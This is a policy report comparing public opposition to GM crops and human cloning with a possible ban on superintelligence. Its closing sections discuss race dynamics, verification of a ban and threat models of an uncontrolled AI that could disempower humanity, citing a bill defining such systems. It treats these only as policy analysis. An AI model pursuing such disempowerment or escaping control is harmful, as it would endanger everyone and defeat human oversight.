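Public opposition kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of nearly all European fields and most European shops, a far wider restriction than data centers face in the United States. American farmers adopted the same crops within a few years, although many Americans also tell pollsters they want them banned. Europeans objected in larger numbers, but their governments could also block approvals, and their supermarkets stopped selling GM food.

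A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most varieties sold in the 1990s resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller, which saved farmers money but gave shoppers no benefit they could see or taste.

### How GM food left European shops

The European Community's 1990 rules gave governments several chances to stop a GM crop. A company applied in one member state, and the others could object. Even after approval, a government could provisionally ban a product it had reason to think dangerous. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (Lynch and Vogel, 2001) describes an early case in which a company applied in 1994 to sell a GM canola. British regulators backed the application, but Denmark and Austria objected, and approval took until mid-1997, when the company agreed to label the product.

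GM food became a big public issue at the end of 1996, when American exporters shipped soybeans and corn that included GM varieties. Only about 2% of that year's American soybeans were genetically modified, but exporters didn't separate or label them, so European shoppers had no way to avoid them. Earlier that year, the British government had announced that ten people had a fatal brain disease, probably because of exposure to BSE ("mad cow disease"). The government had spent years insisting that British beef was safe.

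People had just learned from BSE that officials could be badly wrong about food, although BSE had nothing to do with GM food. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% to 40%, according to Lynch and Vogel. Monsanto, the American company that sold most of the seeds, ran a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France to improve its reputation. The share of British consumers with negative opinions rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it, though hostile newspaper coverage may have caused the increase.

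The best measurements for Europe as a whole come from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, classified people as opponents if they said GM food was useless, risky and morally unacceptable and should not be encouraged. People counted as supporters if they said it was useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they thought it was risky.

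| | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, as a share of opponents and supporters | 39% | 53% |
| Opponents, as a share of all respondents | 20% | 24% |
| Supporters, as a share of all respondents | 32% | 21% |

The 53% majority against GM food therefore excludes more than half of the respondents, who gave other combinations of answers or skipped a question. Support fell by 11 points, while firm opposition grew by only four. Europe could restrict GM food without a majority of committed opponents because few people were willing to defend it.

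Supermarkets acted against GM food before most governments did. In Britain, the frozen-food chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised products without GM soy, and Sainsbury's and other chains followed. Gaskell thinks they were mainly protecting their competitive position. But people in focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that the food was unsafe, so the shops' response to public worry increased it. By January 2000, when the EU required labels on food with at least 1% GM content, shops sold hardly any food that needed one.

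### The halt in approvals

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops. An approval needed 62 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and the five countries had 30, enough to prevent one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still approve a crop when ministers failed to agree. It had done so in December 1996 for a Swiss company's corn, but several governments and the European Parliament had protested, and after 1999 it let applications wait.

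A change of government could reverse a country's position on GM crops. France had been one of their strongest supporters under Prime Minister Alain Juppé. The Green Party joined the government after the 1997 election, and its environment minister, Dominique Voynet, refused written consent for two GM foods that had already won approval.

The EU never formally adopted the halt in approvals and denied that it existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2003, saying the halt had begun in October 1998, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that there had been a general halt from June 1999 to August 2003 and that it had caused undue delay, as the U.S. trade representative's office reports in *Measures Affecting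 the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

The ruling had little practical effect. The EU had already resumed approvals in May 2004 with an imported sweet corn. According to Lieberman and Zito's *Contested frames*, the panel imposed no sanctions and told the EU only to follow its own approval procedure in future. Four years later, GM food was still hard to find in European shops. The WTO could insist that the EU reach decisions, but it could not make governments vote in favor or supermarkets stock the food.

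Some countries also banned crops that the EU had approved. Until 2015, they had to argue that a crop endangered health or the environment. A directive that year let them refuse cultivation for other reasons, such as farm policy or land use. Within months, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom for some regions.

The opt-out was meant to let willing countries go ahead, but the EU approved no new GM crop for cultivation in the following decade. European farmers could still grow one insect-resistant corn from 1998, and they grew it mostly in Spain. Public attitudes are only a rough guide to which countries opted out. In Gaskell's 1999 figures, the Netherlands had the lowest share of opponents among opponents and supporters combined (25%), and Spain had the next lowest (30%), yet the Netherlands opted out and Spain did not.

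### Switzerland's five-year pause

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a proposal by collecting enough signatures. In 1998 they rejected a broad initiative against genetic engineering that would also have restricted medical research. In November 2005, 55.7% voted for a much milder proposal, a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops that kept research and imports legal. The government had recommended a no vote.

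Parliament has extended the moratorium every time it was due to expire, most recently to the end of 2030, when a pause that voters approved for five years will have lasted 25. It extended the moratorium in 2012, months after a national research program reported finding no harm to health or the environment from GM plants. Supporters also wanted to protect Swiss farming's reputation as natural, a concern that evidence of safety does not address. Each extension was also easy to accept because no Swiss farmer was growing GM crops and would have to stop.

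### Few restrictions in the United States

American regulation also began cautiously. In 1974 leading scientists called for a temporary halt to some genetic engineering research, and in 1976 the government issued rules for laboratories it funded. But in the 1980s a White House working group, which met in private, decided that existing laws were enough for GM products. Regulators would judge a tomato by its properties, regardless of how it was made. Congress never had to vote on whether to allow GM crops, so opponents had no bill to defeat.

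The crops then spread before most people noticed. Lynch and Vogel report that the area planted with them grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998, and that by late 1999 about 60% of food in grocery stores came from GM seeds. In August 1999, only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food.

Americans were also less worried than Europeans. In the late 1990s, 14% of Americans considered genetic modification a serious risk in food, compared with 39% of people in Britain, 50% in Germany and 69% in Austria. But in a January 1999 *Time* poll, 81% of Americans supported mandatory labels on GM food. Frito-Lay, McDonald's and Gerber announced that they would avoid GM ingredients, but few competitors followed.

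Congress did not require labels on GM food until 2016, when it replaced a stricter Vermont law. Companies must disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but they can do so with a small symbol or a code for shoppers to scan. Labeling, which four in five Americans had supported, took 17 years to become federal law, and the law does not stop anyone from growing or selling GM food.

### Why Europe restricted GM crops and the United States didn't

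Lynch and Vogel give good reasons to doubt the theory that Europe was protecting its farmers from American competition. Europe grew at most 12% of the soybeans it used, so restricting imports mainly raised the price of animal feed. Large farmers' groups in France and Britain wanted to plant GM seeds themselves, and European biotechnology companies lost sales in their home market.

Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, attribute the difference between Europe and the United States to how well each side could organize. European campaigners could lobby national governments as well as EU institutions, and needed to persuade only some of them. Public outrage also split the industry, because supermarkets could drop GM food without losing much, while seed companies could not. In the United States, farmers and seed companies stayed united, and centralized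 regulators largely excluded campaigners.

Distrust of regulators made European opposition stronger. According to *More than a Food Fight* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, people in Britain had come to trust only "independent" science, and many trusted Greenpeace more than their own government. The United States had no recent food scandal comparable to BSE (mad cow disease). But distrust can't fully explain the opposition, because Europeans accepted other products of genetic engineering. Gaskell found them very positive about using modified bacteria to make medicines such as insulin.

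The difference was probably that medicines offered an obvious benefit. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) grouped respondents to the 1999 Eurobarometer by whether they saw benefits in GM food and whether they saw risks.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Attitude to developing it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits but no risks | 14% | 81% in favor |
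| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% in favor |
| Risks but no benefits | 62% | 83% opposed |
| Neither | 6% | Not given |

Support for GM food was at least 35 points higher among people who saw both benefits and risks than among those who saw only risks, and 29 points lower than among those who saw only benefits. Benefits therefore mattered at least as much as risks, and telling people that GM food was safe would not have given them a reason to want it. Some people may have denied that it had benefits because they already disliked it, so the figures probably overstate how many people a useful product would have won over.

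The approval system and the timing explain the difference between European and American laws on GM crops better than the lack of benefit to shoppers does, since American shoppers saw no more benefit than European ones. European governments had to take a position on each new crop during a food scandal, when almost no one in Europe was growing GM crops. By the time Americans paid attention, a ban would have harmed thousands of farmers and emptied store shelves.

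### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked whether Americans' opposition to genetic modification depended on its risks. In 2013 they recruited an online sample that matched the US population on age, sex and income. Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

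Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) were opposed. Of those, 366 (71%) also wanted a ban regardless of the risks and benefits. They made up 46% of the whole sample, and the researchers call them absolutists.

The researchers think disgust is part of the reason. Participants read about people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. People who felt more disgust wanted stricter laws than people who felt less, even when both saw the same risks and benefits. But "disgusting" can also mean upsetting or creepy, so some of these ratings may reflect worry.

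Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the data and argued that the absolutists were worried about harm after all. Among absolutists, the perceived risk of GM food predicted support for restrictions far better than disgust did (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.08). Perceived risk also mattered more to absolutists than to other participants. Gray and Schein conclude that perceived risk explained more than 30 times as much variation as disgust, but their method exaggerates the gap because disgusted people also tend to see more risk.

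They also object to the question, because people who think GM food causes cancer may be unable to imagine a version with great benefits and minor risks, and so may answer about the food they believe exists. Most people would also say that child prostitution should be illegal whatever its benefits, because it harms children. This criticism is strong against the claim that absolutists don't care about harm, but weaker against the claim that they refuse to weigh harms against benefits, since someone can believe a practice is harmful and also refuse any trade-off.

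Agreement bias could also have inflated the number of absolutists. Another 56 people agreed both that they didn't oppose genetic engineering and that it should be illegal, which suggests some answered carelessly. The question also covered animals, and some people who objected to modifying animals may have accepted modified corn.

The researchers ran a pilot study of 355 people to test whether arguments could reduce absolutism. Absolutists made up 35% of those who answered before reading ten arguments for GM food and 29% of those who answered afterward. The difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size. Information may also have little effect on people who already feel sure of themselves, as the strongest opponents did in the study by Fernbach and colleagues.

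Later surveys found even more absolutists. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France wanted a ban regardless. Slides for the researchers' 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, give the absolutists' shares of everyone surveyed as 53%, 73% and 85%.

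If those figures are right, about half of Americans say they want GM food banned whatever the evidence. Yet most American supermarkets sell it, and many of the people who want a ban probably eat it, knowingly or not. Strong opinions in a survey can therefore have almost no effect on the law if people don't vote on the issue or change what they buy.

### Costs, benefits and Golden Rice

American farmers bore some of the cost of Europe's restrictions. Their share of Europe's corn imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, and Lynch and Vogel cite an estimate of $200 million a year in lost corn sales. American soybean exports to Europe fell by more, from $2.6 billion to $1 billion, but the U.S. Department of Agriculture attributed most of one year's decline to cheaper soybeans from Argentina, many of which were also genetically modified. European livestock continued to eat GM feed, although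 shops kept GM ingredients out of food for people.

The restrictions mainly benefited Europeans by letting them avoid food they didn't want. There is little sign that they also protected people's health. Scott and colleagues cite the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which says that every respected organization to examine the evidence has found GM food no riskier than other food. Caution was easier to justify in the 1990s, when people had been eating GM food for only a few years. Environmental worries also had some basis. In 1999, researchers at Cornell University found in laboratory tests that an insect-resistant corn could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars as well as pests.

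The most serious accusation against opponents is that they delayed Golden Rice, a crop that supporters say could have saved many children. Scientists modified the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill children in poor countries. Critics answer that vitamin supplements and more varied diets are better remedies, and some fear that the rice would make other GM crops more acceptable.

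A feeding study found that Golden Rice was an effective source of vitamin A, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015 over research ethics, as Food Politics' *Retraction of the Golden Rice paper* (2015) describes. The retraction does not show that the result was wrong. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers and environmental groups sued.

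Opposition has delayed Golden Rice, but so has the work of breeding it into local varieties without reducing harvests. Nobody knows how many children the delay harmed, because that depends on how many farmers would have planted the rice and how many families at risk would have eaten it. Still, children at risk of blindness had far more to lose than European shoppers with plenty of other food. In Scott and colleagues' pilot study, benefits for the global poor were among the most persuasive arguments for GM food, but even these didn't convince absolutists.

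### Looser rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing has changed the debate because it can alter a plant without adding DNA from another species. The best-known technique, CRISPR, lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen place, and some of the resulting changes could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants still fell under the rules for GM crops. Farming and food businesses spent years pressing for those rules to change.

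On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament announced new rules that divide gene-edited plants into two categories (*New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and approval under the old rules. So do plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce their own insecticide, however small the change, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

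The EU therefore kept its strict rules for the main kinds of GM crop that Europeans had rejected in the 1990s. Parliament's examples of newly permitted plants included low-gluten wheat, which offers some shoppers the visible benefit that the first GM foods lacked. The new rules do not cover farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

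Opponents of the change accuse Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and plant breeders, according to a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). A coalition of 30 farming and food organizations welcomed the rules as the end of more than eight years of negotiations, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The rules will apply from 2028, almost three decades after the five governments declared their halt.

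Europe's unofficial halt in approvals lasted about five years, but its effects lasted much longer because restarting approvals required governments, farmers and shops to act, while keeping GM crops out required almost nothing. Switzerland's moratorium had an expiry date, but parliament kept postponing it. These cases show that a temporary restriction can last for decades when few people in the country have anything to lose from it, and that lawmakers may find it easier to exempt a new technique than to repeal the rules for the old one. They can't be used to estimate how long a typical ban lasts, because opponents won at the start in both.

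## Why did near-universal opposition to human cloning produce only partial bans?

Almost everyone opposed cloning a baby, but lawmakers disagreed about whether a ban should also cover cloned embryos for medical research. In the U.S. Senate and at the United Nations, each side rejected the other's version, so neither body produced a binding ban. No one has produced a verified cloned baby, even in countries that never banned cloning one. The difficulty of cloning and the lack of customers probably explain this at least as well as public disapproval does.

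### Opinion after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from another sheep. A surrogate mother carried the embryo and gave birth to Dolly, a genetic copy of the sheep that the udder cell came from. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *Human Cloning* (2006).

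Nobody knew whether the method would work in people, but discussion immediately turned to human cloning. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the law professor Greely (2020) recalls talk of designer babies and armies of cloned slaves.

When Gallup first asked in 2001, 88% of Americans said cloning humans is morally wrong. In May 2026, 86% did, and the figure has never fallen below 81%. Cloning humans and having an extramarital affair are the least accepted of the 20 behaviors in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

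The cloning question in Gallup's *America* (2003) asks for a moral judgment "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal", so it doesn't measure support for a ban. But in January 2003, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning intended to produce a human birth should be illegal. That is almost three times the share who said in 2025 that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

These views have not softened as cloning has become more familiar. In 2026, 64% of Americans called animal cloning wrong, about the same as in 2001. Yet Greely thinks cloning animals has become fairly normal, now that companies clone pets and a champion polo team rides cloned ponies.

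Opinion was much more divided on cloning for medicine, as Gallup found when it asked about different purposes.

| Purpose of cloning | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Birth of a human being | 8% | 90% |
| Human embryos for medical research | 34% | 61% |
| Adult human cells for medical research | 51% | 44% |
| Human organs or body parts for transplants | 59% | 37% |

If the same people answered every question, at least a fifth of them favored cloning organs but opposed cloning embryos for research. Scientists hoped to grow replacement tissue from cloned embryos, so some of these people wanted the treatment but opposed the most likely way of getting it.

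In another January 2003 question, 59% said human cloning should be banned, 34% wanted to allow it for research and 4% wanted no ban. More than nine in ten therefore seem to have wanted some kind of ban, but they disagreed about whether to allow cloning for research, so any ban would have disappointed one of the two larger groups.

### The first restrictions

Eight days after the announcement about Dolly, President Clinton ordered federal agencies not to fund human cloning and asked private companies to refrain from it. Congress had already forbidden the health department to fund research that creates or destroys embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* calls Clinton's limit largely symbolic, because privately funded laboratories could carry on. In June 1997 Clinton's bioethics commission recommended a law that would ban cloning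 a child and expire after three to five years, but Congress never passed one.

In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the EU, opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, and it lets each of them define "human being", so governments that disagreed about whether embryos count could still sign.

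Britain banned the cloning of babies but let scientists clone embryos under license. Parliament hurried through the ban in late 2001, after a court found that existing rules on embryos did not cover cloned ones. The law made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo not made by fertilization. A team at the University of Newcastle received a license to clone embryos in 2004 and announced a cloned embryo the next year.

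### Deadlock in Congress

American lawmakers had the same option and rejected it. The main votes there and at the United Nations were as follows.

| Date | Body | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | U.S. Senate | End debate on whether to take up a ban on all human cloning | 42–54, with 60 votes needed |
| July 2001 | U.S. House | Ban all human cloning | Passed, 265–162 |
| February 2003 | U.S. House | Ban only cloning to produce a baby, for ten years | Failed, 174–231 |
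| February 2003 | U.S. House | Ban all human cloning | Passed, 241–155 |
| November 2003 | UN legal committee | Postpone the debate on a treaty | Passed, 80–79, with 15 abstentions |
| March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Adopt a non-binding declaration | Passed, 84–34, with 37 abstentions |

The Senate vote came after Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced a plan to clone a human being. Democrats, supported by biotechnology companies and medical researchers, proposed to ban only cloned babies. Republican leaders, supported by anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives, proposed to ban cloned embryos as well.

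Some conservatives hesitated over the broader bill. Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina saw "no acceptable justification for replicating another human being", according to the Congressional Record (1998). But a letter explaining how the bill could hold back diabetes treatments convinced him that it needed more thought, as Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld. Eleven Republicans voted against taking up the bill. Even with their votes, its supporters would have had only 53.

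Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the narrower ban, argued that there was no hurry because no reputable scientist wanted to clone a human being and nobody yet could. Once the Republican bill had failed, the biotechnology industry made no effort to pass Kennedy's, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

Around the start of 2001, two more teams announced plans to clone people, and that July the House passed a total ban. It got votes from 200 of the 221 Republicans and 63 of the 210 Democrats, including a dozen liberals, most of whom had perfect records of supporting abortion rights. The bill would also have banned importing treatments made from cloned embryos.

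President Bush endorsed the Senate version in April 2002. Forty Nobel laureates announced their opposition the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Both Senate bills seemed to be a few votes short of a majority. Supporters of research cloning considered adding more regulation, and supporters of a total ban tested interest in a moratorium, but the two sides could not agree and the Senate never voted. The House passed a total ban again in 2003, and the Senate again did not vote on it.

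### The dispute over research cloning

Cloning a baby and cloning an embryo for research begin with the same steps. Someone then either places the embryo in a womb or takes it apart for stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. Cells from an embryo cloned from a patient would match that patient, so the immune system should not reject them.

People who considered an embryo a human life could not accept a law that banned only cloning to produce babies, because it would have let scientists create embryos in order to destroy them. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* makes the underlying argument that "all cloning is 'reproductive'" because it always produces a new human embryo.

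Supporters of a total ban also argued that nobody could enforce a partial one (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Once laboratories have cloned embryos, a doctor could implant one in private, and the procedure would look like ordinary fertility treatment. This is a strong practical argument, and it doesn't depend on an embryo's moral status.

Supporters of research cloning replied that a very early embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet an individual. They thought licensing, as in Britain, could prevent cloned embryos from being implanted, and that a total ban would deny patients future cures. Many supporters of abortion rights also feared that protecting cloned embryos would strengthen the legal case for protecting all embryos.

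Each side therefore preferred passing nothing to passing the other's bill. Passing nothing also seemed to carry little risk, since no birth was imminent and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that nobody could attempt human cloning without its permission. Some legal scholars doubted that the FDA had this authority, because its claim relied on treating a cloned embryo as a drug. The FDA could also consider only safety and effectiveness, so it would have had no grounds to refuse a safe method.

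A pause on research cloning came closest to winning support from both sides. In 2002, the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed cloning to produce babies, but split 10 to 7 in favor of a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The majority included two members who saw nothing wrong with the research but wanted more time for discussion.

By April 2006, 13 states had banned cloning to produce a baby, and the other 37 had no such ban of their own. Louisiana's had expired in 2003. At least six of the 13 had also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it.

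### A divided United Nations

The same dispute ended work on a treaty. Costa Rica, with American support, proposed a ban on all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and others wanted a treaty that would ban cloning to produce babies but let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research. In November 2003 the legal committee voted to postpone the matter by a margin of one vote, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Belgium and its allies voted for the delay, which avoided a vote on the total ban.

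Negotiators later settled for a declaration that calls on countries to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments read this differently. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), Britain's delegate voted against the text because it could mean a total ban, while Russia's delegate voted for it and hoped that countries would still allow research.

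The 84 to 34 vote for the UN declaration on human cloning is a poor measure of opinion on cloning. The countries in favor made up 44% of the 191 members. Canada and Norway voted against the declaration, although both prohibited cloning for reproduction and for research at home. Singapore's delegate said that everyone wanted to ban cloned babies, but that countries opposed to medical research had "hijacked" this concern. Britain continued to license cloning for research.

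### Why has nobody cloned a baby?

Several people have claimed to have cloned a human or to be close to doing so. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002. It later claimed that 14 cloned babies had been born but never allowed independent tests. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, reported pregnancies but no births.

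Many countries have never banned cloning a baby, and Greely calls the lack of any known serious attempt since then "a real mystery". Part of the explanation is that nobody could do it for the first 16 years after Dolly. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its work on cloning and succeeded with human embryos only in 2013. So only the years since 2013 test whether public disapproval holds people back.

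Cloning a person would still be dangerous. Chinese scientists announced the first cloned monkeys in 2018, after about 80 cloned embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. At that rate, each human birth would take about 40 embryos, along with women willing to provide eggs and to risk pregnancies that would probably fail. Many cloned animals are also born with abnormalities.

Scientists also lost their main reason to perfect human cloning. In 2006 and 2007, researchers found ways to turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like those from an embryo. This offered patient-matched tissue without eggs or embryos, which made the cloning research that had divided Congress much less valuable. For people who want to change their children's genes, gene editing is now more tempting than cloning.

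Disapproval and law probably helped deter human cloning. The FDA investigated Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, which closed soon afterward. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist behind the first gene-edited babies, received a three-year prison sentence, which may have discouraged others from trying to clone a baby. But Greely doubts that experts simply persuaded the public, and points out that there are still grieving parents, ambitious scientists and eccentric billionaires. Someone may also have cloned a child in secret.

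### Other technologies people chose not to build

A few researchers study such cases to learn whether societies can give up a technology they want. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the law site Verfassungsblog, collects dozens of examples. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radioactive dust as a weapon. Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens because they remember only the weapons that countries built.

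A ban can work even when its legal force is doubtful. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The FDA's disputed claim of authority over human cloning may have had a similar effect in the United States.

Other examples are weaker. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of gasoline cars, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. A list of abandoned technologies can't show how often attempts at restraint fail.

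AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to profit substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has studied three in detail, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes:

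- Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could save many countries money and lives. Italy banned it, and safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier. Ethical objections and review boards stood in the way.

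The group concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something useful. The group's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to break those norms. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little more by selling a vaccine a month earlier.

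In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) includes human cloning and genetically modified foods among valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has slowed, and notes that countries held back on cloning without any explicit agreement. But it is unclear who would have made much money from cloning people. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts lists modified crops and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

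### Cloning, modified crops and superintelligence

Four questions help to show whether a ban on superintelligence would be as easy to keep as a ban on cloned babies.

| Question | Cloned babies | Modified crops | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits from breaking a ban? | A few clinics | Farmers and seed companies | AI companies, if they can control it |
| Can others detect a breach? | Seldom before birth | Usually, by testing plants or food | Perhaps, by monitoring chips and data centers |
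| Can a law spare useful work? | Yes, by banning only implantation | Partly, as with Europe's imports of animal feed | Only roughly, by limiting computation |
| Does a rival country gain? | Very little | Some farm exports | Possibly a decisive lead |

The clearest difference between cloning and AI is profit. Animal cloning supports a few small firms, while Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in a single investment. Maas thinks a technology is easier to abandon if it takes a long time to develop and earns nothing along the way. AI companies can sell every improvement on the way to superintelligence. Similarly, American farmers kept growing genetically modified crops once the crops had saved them money.

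A large data center is much easier to find than a fertility clinic where one patient is carrying a cloned embryo. But AI Impacts points out that outsiders may not be able to tell a data center that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Inspectors would need access to the chips or records inside, and even that might not reveal the research into better algorithms that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also forbids.

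AI and cloning are most alike in how hard it is to ban the extreme outcome most people reject without also blocking useful work. In both cases, steps toward that outcome are also useful for medicine. Britain could ban placing cloned embryos in a womb and still allow research on them, because an embryo in a dish can't become a baby on its own. Nobody has found an equally clear place to draw the line for AI, and a limit on computation would also affect models like those already on sale. Opponents of superintelligence could therefore split as opponents of cloning did, with one side insisting on broad limits and the other refusing to give up medical research.

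Voters seem more flexible about AI than senators were about cloning, since most respondents to the AI Policy Institute's June survey would accept either standards or a ban rather than have no regulation. Organized groups may be less flexible. Campaigners who expect AI to cause human extinction may reject weak standards that make it look safe, and companies may prefer no law to a strict one.

A substitute could weaken the dispute over banning superintelligence, as reprogrammed skin cells did for research cloning. If specialized AI could find new medicines without being generally smarter than people, patients would lose less from a ban on superintelligence. But there would still be military and commercial reasons to build it.

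### Could countries keep a ban on superintelligence?

The usual objection to an AI ban is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium in only one country would give China a huge advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced plans to build superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. No government had a similar reason to fear human cloning in another country.

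In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) answer with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs each country C. A country that races while the other pauses always wins, and two countries that pause have an even chance of winning safely later. If the rival pauses, a country can expect:

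Racing: 0.85 − 0.15C

Pausing: 0.5

Pausing is better when C is above about 2.3, which means a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction would put C far higher. But if the rival races, pausing no longer reduces the risk and only guarantees a loss, so racing is better whatever C is. Each country therefore has to trust the other to pause.

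In the full model, a country with a large enough lead can pause and still win, so pausing can be the better choice for both countries if a catastrophe would be very severe. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is more stable when winning brings a smaller advantage. These results depend on what leaders believe, and a government that puts the risk at 1% would see much less reason to stop. The researchers acknowledge that a pause could also fail because countries can't verify that others are keeping it.

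Grace argues that racing to build superintelligence makes no sense if its makers can't control it, because it would be worthless to them. Governments and companies that understood the danger would not want to build one, so a ban would be partly self-enforcing, as with cloning. But developers may think their own system is the safe exception, which weakens the argument.

Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out AI Impacts' three case studies, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading. Heninger also doubts that a less cautious rival always gains an advantage. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. The first argument applies to superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, though many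 companies already have the chips and skills to work toward it.

An AI ban that worked as well as the one on cloning might still not be enough. One secretly cloned baby would be a tragedy mainly for the people involved, and doubling the number of nuclear plants about doubles the waste. But AI Impacts points out that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, so a ban that almost everyone obeyed could still fail completely. Grace responds that even a temporary delay has value. A ban that held for 20 years before someone broke it would give researchers 20 more years to learn how to control such a system.

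## Has the demand for a ban changed AI policy?

Public opposition has changed the law on data centers in many parts of the United States, but it has not produced a ban on advanced AI. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a ban nor binding safety standards for the most powerful systems. Standards look much more likely than a ban because most politicians and company leaders who want more caution are asking for standards.

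### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and unveiled the bill on September 23. Sanders and Casar summarize its main provisions, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds some details:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. The definition covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the U.S. government.
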